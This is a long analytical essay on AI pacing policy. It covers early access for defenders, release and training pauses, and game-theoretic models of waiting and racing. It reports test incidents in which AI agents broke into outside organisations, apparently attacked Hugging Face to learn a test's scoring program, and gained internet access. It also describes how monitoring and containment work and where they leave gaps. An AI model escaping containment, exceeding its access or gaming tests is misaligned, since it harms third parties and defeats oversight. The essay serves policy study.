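Not every bypass ends defenders' head start, as the Amazon report showed. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easily people can find and use it. A bypass that unlocks only what Haiku 4.5 can do would score low. A universal bypass that unlocked the full cyber skills of Mythos 5 would immediately end defenders' head start over anyone who knew it. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal bypass for Fable 5.

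### A formal model of early access

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with three players, an AI lab, a defender and an adversary, to study how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. The lab moves first and chooses a number of rounds, *W*, during which only the defender has the model. It can also release the model to both sides at once (*W* = 0) or withhold it from both.

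The defender and adversary then play up to 48 rounds, each representing a week. In every round, each side attempts one step on one flaw without knowing the other's current move, though both can see all earlier progress. The defender must find the flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it. The adversary must find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack again in every later round. Once a patch is out, the adversary can also compare the old and new versions of the program to learn where the flaw was. Landolt and colleagues note that this used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

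The adversary's gain equals the defender's loss. The lab works backwards from the last round to predict how both sides will play for each possible *W*, and chooses the one that maximises

*defender's welfare* − *c* × *rounds withheld from the adversary*,

where *c* is the cost of each round of delay.

A step that succeeds with probability *κ* in each round takes 1/*κ* rounds on average. The estimated probability rises from 0.22 with Opus 4.6 to 0.31 with Mythos Preview for finding a flaw, from 0.14 to 0.26 for building an exploit, from 0.24 to 0.31 for building a patch, and from 0.29 to 0.37 for testing it. Shipping the patch always takes one round, and all users have it nine rounds later. For a single flaw, these figures give the following average times in weeks.

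| Milestone | Both sides have Opus 4.6 | Both sides have Mythos Preview | Only the defender has Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary has an exploit | 11.7 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| Defender ships a patch | 13.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| All users have the patch | 22.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

When both sides switch to Mythos Preview, the adversary needs 40% less time, but the defender ships a patch only 23% sooner and protects all users only 14% sooner. One reason is that the estimated chance of building an exploit nearly doubles, while the defender's chances rise much less. The other is that AI does not speed up shipping or installation in the model. Even if AI doubled the chances of success for every other step on both sides, users would still need nine weeks to install the patch.

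With early access, the defender ships the patch about a week and a half before the adversary has an exploit, instead of three weeks after. Many users are still unprotected when the adversary has the exploit, so early access reduces the damage but doesn't prevent all of it.

Landolt and colleagues solved the game for four successive model releases, with 150 random draws of the success chances for each. Giving the defender early access was the lab's best choice in 80 to 95% of draws, depending on the release. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it was best in 95% of draws, and the typical early-access window was 12 weeks. With two flaws instead of one, the best window was 24 weeks, which reduced the share of rounds with an attack from 34% under an immediate public release to 27%. Counted from 7 April, a 12-week window would have ended on 30 June and a 24-week window on 22 September.

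### How far to trust the 80 to 95 percent

The success chances are GPT-5.1's estimates from published test results, not rates observed in attacks or repairs. Landolt and colleagues asked the model to play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Using one outside model kept the rated models from judging themselves. But all five experts run on the same system, so an error they share would not show up as disagreement. The random draws reflect only how much the five answers differed, so they probably understate the real uncertainty.

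Project Glasswing provides a rough check on the game. With the estimates for Mythos Preview, a patch in the game takes nearly seven weeks on average to build, test and ship. Anthropic reported an average of two weeks for the serious flaws that maintainers patched, but most reported flaws stayed open far longer. The game's fixed weekly chance of patching fits neither the quick repairs nor the long queue well. The game also includes at most three flaws, to keep the computation manageable, while open-source maintainers received more than 5,000 reports.

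Part of the result is built into the game. The defender gains from a better tool, and the adversary can do less damage without it, so early access always helps the defender. The draws test whether this benefit exceeds the cost of delay. No public data exist for that cost, so Landolt and colleagues set it within a range where a limited window can be the best choice. A lab that loses much more by waiting would choose a shorter window or none. The percentages are therefore not the probability that early access is the right policy.

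The game also leaves out rival labs and safeguards. An adversary in the game keeps the old model until the lab releases the new one, but a real attacker could turn to another company's model, so the game makes the head start look more secure than it is. When the window ends, the adversary in the game gets the new model's full abilities, whereas Fable 5 blocks the most dangerous ones, so the game makes a public release look more dangerous than it is. The study gives a good reason to release a hacking model to defenders first, but it can't be used to work out how many weeks to wait.

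### Telling a useful head start from an unnecessary one

A year with few attacks would not prove that the delay worked. Attacks could also stay rare because Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic believed, or because attackers still had no tool as capable.

Researchers will be able to run a better test once an open-weight model reaches the same level. They could use that model to attack the versions of important programs that were in use in April 2026 and the versions in use at the time of the test. If it breaks into many of the old versions and few of the new ones, the repairs made a difference. They would also need to test comparable software that no Glasswing partner or Anthropic scan had covered, to see how much of that difference early access explains.

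Researchers could test now whether defenders needed Mythos Preview, by giving it and Opus 4.6 the same budget and the same unpatched code and counting the confirmed flaws per hour of human checking. If Opus 4.6 did nearly as well, Anthropic could have started the repairs earlier with a model that was already public. Epoch AI's results suggest that Opus 4.6 is much worse than Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working exploits. If it were nearly as good at that too, keeping Mythos Preview from attackers would have achieved little.

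Anthropic's ledger will later help show whether defenders found a flaw before criminals used it. For each finding that it reports or plans to report, the company publishes a dated digital fingerprint and later reveals the details, so outsiders can confirm that the two match. If criminals break into systems in 2027 through a flaw that the ledger dates to 2026, defenders will have found it in time but failed to repair it.

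## Does delaying a release help if harm can begin during training and testing?

A developer that postpones only a model's public release still faces the dangers of testing and internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, said in July 2026 that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Axios quotes him as saying that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already".

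### Test incidents in 2026

Models from four companies broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. In the largest known case, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's August investigation, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei wrote in September that the attack did little tangible damage, but that more capable systems behaving the same way could disrupt digital infrastructure.

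The announcement dates below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What its models did | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test | About 700 agents |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into outside organisations during tests | Three organisations |
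| 5 August | Meta | Broke into another company while the security start-up Irregular was testing them | One company |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into outside companies during a hacking test in May | Three companies |

None of these incidents has had significant consequences so far, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The list is probably incomplete, because OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In late September, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

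Developers run so many tests that even very rare failures are likely to occur. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. If one run in 100,000 led to a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in among 141,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^141,000 ≈ 0.76.

Outsiders may also learn of an incident late. Google disclosed its incidents four months after they happened, following an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

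The incidents confirm that harm can begin before release, but release can still add risk. It lets anyone try to use the model for a crime, whereas harm during a test can come only from the developer's own agents, which the developer can shut down.

### What a delay at each stage can prevent

| What the developer postpones | What this can prevent for now | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | All harm from the new model, including theft of its weights | Harm from existing models |
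| Reinforcement learning | Unauthorised actions during this training, and any dangerous skills or behaviour it would produce | Theft of the base model |
| Internal use | Unauthorised actions in the company's systems, misuse by staff, damage to successor models | Incidents during training and tests, and theft |
| Public release | Misuse by outsiders, unauthorised actions in customers' systems | All harm inside the company, and attacks on outsiders that start there |

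How much a later release helps therefore depends on the risk in question. Let *I* be the expected harm per week from a model's use inside the company, and *P* the additional harm per week once outsiders can use it. While the release is on hold and internal use continues, the developer avoids a share of

*P* / (*I* + *P*).

For misuse, the share of expected harm that comes from outside use is large, because nearly all potential criminals are outside the company. If they account for 95% of the expected harm, a delay avoids that 95% for as long as it lasts. For catastrophes caused by a misaligned model, the share may be small. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes catastrophic harm of this sort from outside use as "unlikely compared with internal usage". If outside use accounted for only 10% of the expected harm, delaying the release would leave the other 90% in place.

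A delay can still reduce the second risk if the developer uses the time to observe the model in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new evaluations based on those failures. If OpenAI had released the model straight after the original tests, customers would have encountered the same failures.

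But AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that well-intentioned delays may do harm by widening the gap between the models inside AI companies and those the public can use. The post tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless AI development slows too. If development continues at the usual pace, three months without a release adds about 3.5 points to that gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Governments and outside researchers then know less about what the strongest models can do, and defenders have weaker tools than the developer's own staff.

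Government testing can add to the risk before release. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, the US testing framework reportedly encourages companies to share a model only when it is "as close to public release as possible". Once a company has shared the model, its employees can no longer use it. Companies therefore have a reason to finish using a model internally before sharing it, so the government may test it only after the riskiest period inside the company.

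### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's pauses affected training and internal use, which delaying a release does not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each type of work separately before allowing it to resume.

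OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly because OpenAI needed them to check its new safeguards. tbreak notes that customers could still use the models OpenAI had already released.

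OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work more strictly from the internet and other internal systems. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, so the monitoring limits how long an attack lasts but may not stop a quick one.

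On 20 September, about a month after this announcement, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped the training run. It then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August, but as worded, it did not cover less capable models or work without tools, such as pretraining.

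Before ending the pause, OpenAI barred internet access from its research environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed. It also improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to an October statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

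Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches.

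The August measures were not enough to prevent the September incident. They may still have helped, since OpenAI contained this incident, but two cases are too few to tell. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks that earlier tests, stronger isolation and monitoring help but do not solve the underlying problem, because it is hard to contain something much smarter than its designers. Developers can fix known weaknesses during an 11-day pause, but the same environment may not contain a more capable model.

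### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Four of the measures concern timing, and each affects a different step.

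| Step | What Anthropic postpones | What can continue | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | Smaller experiments and work with existing models | From November to January, or longer if safety and security are not good enough |
| General release | New frontier models for the general public | Use of models already released | Until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |
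| Internal use | Some internal launches of new models | Use of models already in service | No fixed period announced |
| Research on successors | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Use of that model for safety, alignment and security research | 14 days after training |

In the summary of *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) confuses the pretraining delay with a release delay, as other press accounts do. The hold on general releases has no end date and depends on the classifiers that detect misuse. It does not cover Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November.

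The limit on internal use has received the least attention. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had also delayed launching models inside the company and that Amodei called the delays costly.

Delaying pretraining helps protect the model's weights from theft. If Anthropic had started in November and waited only before reinforcement learning, a valuable base model might have been stored on less secure systems during the wait. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

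Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. He presents the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

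The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's staff can use a new model for other work during those two weeks, so the wait does not prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions. The wait gives the company time to find faults before the model can pass them on to its successor or speed up that successor's development.

Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend. According to Diario TI, the law would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones and would exempt safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

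A simple model shows how such a limit works. Suppose a new model needs *T* days to help produce its successor, and the developer must first wait *w* days. Each generation then takes

*T* + *w* days.

If *T* is 120 days, a 14-day wait makes each generation take 12% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it take 75% longer. If AI cuts *T* to 20 days, the 14-day wait makes each generation take 70% longer, and the 90-day wait makes it take five and a half times as long. The faster AI can build its successor, the more a given wait slows development. Even if *T* fell almost to zero, a 14-day wait would limit development to about 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to between four and six. These figures overstate the effect, because the developer can continue its research with the previous model during the wait.

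Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months.

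Amodei describes the 14 days as "a first small step", which answers Häggström only if longer waits follow. Two weeks is long enough for much of the testing outsiders have done, but some testers of GPT-4 needed two months to find its concerning capabilities. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would have given them enough time.

Both versions depend on someone deciding what the wait covers. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the wait. A new training method might make a model both more obedient and more capable. Under the proposed law, a developer might also avoid the wait by making each model only slightly more capable than the last, unless the agency counts the combined improvement.

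The proposed law would also require risk assessments whenever a developer starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block either step. This responds to Hobbhahn's point, since most existing checks take place shortly before release. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei ignores the motives of the officials who would hold this power. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also argues that large companies would write the rules to keep out competitors. Limiting the law to frontier companies, as Amodei proposes, would spare small firms the cost, but it would not prevent the largest companies from influencing the regulator.

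### Can anyone verify a delay?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start pretraining. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, made a similar criticism of OpenAI's August pause, calling the announcement "the case for safety by press release".

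There is some evidence that Anthropic changed its plans. On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, it told investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company changed its schedule in some way, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But the filing does not show that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. Large projects often slip, and a company can describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure.

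Evaluators who work inside the company could check more, for example by comparing internal schedules with records of chip use and confirming that staff had moved to safety work. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, but thezvi writes that AI companies have not given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of each training schedule in advance and reveal the schedule later, as Anthropic already does with software flaws. This would show whether the schedule had changed, but not whether the original was realistic.

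### Do smaller experiments and rivals cancel the benefit?

Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. Amodei acknowledges in his notes to the essay that this will recover part of the lost time, but by no means all of it. If it recovered a third of the six weeks, the delay would set progress back by four weeks. The model that starts training in January may also use better methods than one that started in November, so the final gap in capability could be even smaller.

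That matters more if the aim is to slow the growth of capabilities than if it is to secure the weights and improve alignment before training begins. Anthropic gets the full six weeks for security and alignment work even if its researchers recover some progress elsewhere. The smaller experiments also carry some risk, especially if they involve strong models with access to tools.

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models while it waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. thezvi's *AI #196* also lists new versions of OpenAI's Astra and Sol models. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If Google uses its models to speed up research while Anthropic waits, Anthropic's delay may affect which company leads more than how soon dangerous capabilities arrive.

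However, the number of releases is weak evidence of how fast Google trains new models, because a company can post-train the same base model several times. The count is also no evidence of how well Google secures its training. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces this uncertainty too. In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

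Rivals' releases weaken the case for delay mainly when the aim is to prevent misuse. They matter much less when the aim is to prevent incidents during training, because those incidents would add to any harm rivals' models cause. A developer that waits still loses part of its lead, so Amodei proposes a law that holds all US frontier companies to the same rules. Such a law would not bind Chinese developers, so he also proposes tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres.

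## When does waiting lower total risk?

While a developer waits, it can make its new model safer, but the models already in use can still cause harm and a rival may release a more dangerous one. Waiting lowers total risk only if the new model becomes safer faster than these other dangers build up. That comparison is fairly simple for a single developer but gets harder when rivals react to the delay.

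### How danger adds up over time

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Summing it over a period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability that the harm happens at some point in the period is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, and the probability is about 11%. The difference between the two matters more when the danger is large. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and halving that hazard lowers the probability only to 50%.

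Hazards from different months can be added, so schedules are easy to compare. A hazard of 2% a month for six months adds up to 0.12, and so does a hazard of 1% a month for a year. A developer that halves the hazard but doubles the time people are exposed to it therefore doesn't lower the total risk.

Some danger grows with the time spent at a given level of capability. For example, criminals can misuse an existing model for as long as it is available. Other danger comes with each advance, because nobody fully knows the properties of a stronger model when its developer first trains or releases it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the first kind state risk and the second step risk. A pause prolongs the state risk but gives developers time to reduce the step risk.

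Suppose existing models carry a state hazard of 0.5% a month and the next model would add a step hazard of 6%. A six-month pause adds 3% of state hazard. If safety work during the pause cuts the step hazard to 2%, the total falls from 6% to 5%. If it cuts the step hazard only to 4%, the total rises to 7%.

Gan's model of AI development has the same property. In its main version, each month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8%, so slower development is safer. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development only lengthens exposure to the hazard.

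### A waiting rule for one developer

Suppose a developer's model would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*(*t*) if released at time *t*, and that this probability falls as the developer does more safety work. While the developer waits, a rival releases first at a rate of *h* per year, and its model would cause a catastrophe with probability *q*. Assume the first release settles the outcome, so no danger remains if it goes well.

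Waiting a little longer, for a time d*t*, lowers the developer's own risk by −*p*′(*t*) d*t*, where *p*′ is the slope of *p*. But with probability *h* d*t* the rival releases during that time, and the world faces a risk of *q* instead of *p*(*t*). The developer should therefore wait while

−*p*′(*t*) > *h*(*q* − *p*(*t*)).

As an invented example, suppose *p* starts at 20% and halves every six months, *q* is 40%, and *h* is 0.5 a year, so the rival needs two years on average. At the start, waiting reduces the developer's own risk at a rate of about 28 percentage points a year and adds risk from the rival at a rate of 10 points a year. The two rates are equal after about 5.5 months, when *p* has fallen to 10.6%.

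If *h* is 2 a year, the rival needs only six months on average. Waiting then adds 40 points of risk a year from the start and removes only 28, so the developer should release at once.

The total probability of catastrophe after a planned wait of *T* years is

*q*(1 − e^(−*hT*)) + *p*(*T*)e^(−*hT*).

| Planned wait | Slow rival (*h* = 0.5) | Fast rival (*h* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% |
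| 3 months | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| 5.5 months | 16.6% | 28.2% |
| 12 months | 18.8% | 35.3% |
| 24 months | 25.7% | 39.3% |

In this example, even the best wait lowers the risk by only about a sixth, because there is a 20% chance that the slow rival releases first. Waiting more than about 14 months is worse than not waiting.

### What the rule takes for granted

The most important assumption is that one release settles the outcome. A safe, very powerful model might do that if its owners could use it to stop or defend against every dangerous model that came later. Otherwise the rival's model can still cause a catastrophe after the careful developer's release. If the rival will release in any case and the two dangers are independent, the total probability is

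1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* at 20% and *q* at 40%, the total risk is 52%. Cutting *p* to 10% lowers it to 46%, however fast the rival is, so coming second does not itself raise the risk. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on what the safer model would prevent its rival from doing. It would probably do very little to prevent accidents during the rival's training.

The rule also depends on how careless the rival is. If *q* were 20%, the same as the developer's risk at the start, the developer should wait 4.6 months even against the fast rival. Immediate release is justified only if the rival's risk is higher than the developer's current risk, not just higher than the developer's risk after waiting.

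A constant *h* means the rival could release at any moment. A developer that knows it has a six-month lead faces almost no chance of being overtaken in the first five months, so it can use most of that time for safety work. A developer that is unsure of its lead has less freedom to do this.

Finally, the rule leaves out harm before release. If using the model inside the company carries a catastrophic hazard of *i* per year, waiting adds a further *i*(1 − *p*) of risk per year. A hazard of 5% a year would shorten the best wait against the slow rival from 5.5 to 3.8 months.

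### Waiting when no rival is close

Even a developer without rivals may have a reason not to wait forever. Binder's 2021 model assumes that humanity faces a constant danger from other causes, such as war or engineered diseases, until it has a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to launch in this model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals this background hazard.

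Replacing the rival in the waiting rule above with a fatal disaster gives Binder's rule. Then *q* is 100%, and the developer waits while −*p*′ exceeds *h*(1 − *p*). If the launch risk *p* shrinks at a continuous rate *r* per year, the developer should launch once it has fallen to *h*/(*r* + *h*).

Bostrom considers a different harm from waiting, which is that about 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

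When developers can also wait for the risk to fall, the best delay in his basic model is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk at the start, *m*₀ the death rate today (1/40 per year) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 per year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives the following delays.

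| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months |
| 99% | 9 months |

The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people gain little by waiting, and if it improves very fast, they soon have most of the benefit.

The two models can imply very different waits for the same technology. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background danger of extinction is 0.2% a year. Under Binder's model, the best choice is to wait more than 22 years, until the risk is about 2%. Under Bostrom's, it is to wait 8 months and launch at a risk of nearly 19%. Safety progress is equally fast in both, but the waits differ because Binder's model counts only what could end humanity, while Bostrom's counts every death that an earlier success might have prevented.

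Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and he notes that analyses that include them can justify very long delays. His case for short delays also depends on the medical benefits he expects from superintelligence. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between building it now and never building it would drop from 97% to 33%. His model therefore shows when people who want long lives might accept the risk of catastrophe, but it can't show that a short delay minimises that risk.

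A more detailed version of Bostrom's model lets the pace of safety progress change over time. He expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months after a very capable system exists, because researchers can finally study the system itself and use it in their work. Progress then slows as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Using tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting a fixed date, since developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. However, the tests he models are weak, and a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes any one of them 80% of the time.

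This plan puts the pause after the system has been built, and in Bostrom's model the system can cause a catastrophe only at launch. If it could break out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did on a smaller scale in July 2026, part of the pause would have to come before the last stages of training. Bostrom also says a pause could backfire by moving development to places where developers are less careful, or by letting better chips and algorithms accumulate, which could make progress more sudden once the pause ended.

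### When rivals cut safety to win

So far the rival's speed and carelessness have been fixed, but a real rival may do less safety work because it fears losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad it is for a team if another team succeeds. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

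The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. Against this, it wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added a risk of *ε*. Gain and loss balance at

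*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose a safety of only 0.4, and a disaster follows 60% of the time.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with *µ* = 2. In this example, more information makes the outcome worse.

| What the teams know | Disaster if *e* = 1 | Disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
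|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking more risk, so it cuts its safety. When the teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team sets its safety level according to its lead over the second. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't make either adjustment, so it chooses a safety level suited to an average race.

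As an exception, if taking risks matters much more than capability and the teams are not very hostile, risk can be lower when every team knows all the teams' strengths than when each knows only its own. In this model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's strength, even its own. This has limited practical use because developers publish their benchmark scores and can hardly avoid knowing roughly where they stand.

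### Releasing early to win customers

Developers can also compete on release date. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies two firms whose models get better and safer with more development time. The firm that releases first wins more than half of the market. If both planned to release on the same day, each could win the larger share by releasing slightly earlier. Both keep moving their planned dates earlier until a firm would earn as much by releasing second with a better model.

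Suppose the first firm to release gets 60% of the market, quality improves continuously, closing 63% of the remaining gap to a perfect model each year, and firms discount future profits by 10% a year. By Qi's formulas, a firm without a rival would release after about 29 months, at 91% of the highest possible quality. With a rival, the first release would come after about 9 months, at 51%. In Qi's example, harm grows with the square of the gap to a perfect model, so the earlier release would do nearly 29 times as much harm.

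Qi calls the preprint preliminary. It has not passed peer review, and parts of it need correction. It has both firms release at the early date, but under its own assumptions one of them would earn 20% more by letting the other go first and releasing the better model later. Correcting this does not change the basic result that competition brings at least one release forward.

Qi's preprint claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse, but the payoffs it states don't support this. Qi assumes that a firm must stop improving its model once it announces that the model is ready, and concludes that firms would announce earlier to keep their place in the queue. However, an equal wait for both firms reduces all their payoffs by the same proportion, so neither has a reason to change its announcement date. A wait still adds no safety if the developer may not work on the model in the meantime.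 Qi finds that a minimum standard works better than a wait, because no firm can gain customers by releasing a model below that standard.

### When competitors slow down without a law

Fear of a shared disaster can also hold firms back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* (between 0 and 1). A disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

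Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. "Pacing" means advancing capability exactly as fast as safety advances. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on how that hazard compares with two cutoffs. The right-hand column shows an invented example with *α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, in which a firm at full speed takes a year to gain one unit of capability.

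| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | They race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible | Below 5% a year |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible | 5 to 10% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is possible, and a race at full speed in all circumstances is not | Above 10% a year |

The lower cutoff comes from checking whether either firm would gain by abandoning an agreement to pace. Suppose both firms are at the safety threshold and one decides to race forever. That firm then sets the frontier alone, so it faces the same danger as if both had raced, and it earns at least as much. So if a joint race is worth more to each firm than joint pacing, either firm can get at least that value by racing alone, and no agreement to pace can last.

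Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A leader that slows down gains if its rival catches up and then slows down too. If the rival would keep racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. These expectations can be self-fulfilling, as Carlsmith warned, so two firms with the same technology and profits can end up racing or pacing depending only on what each expects.

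When the danger is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises to 0.8 in the example, they fall to 2% and 4% a year.

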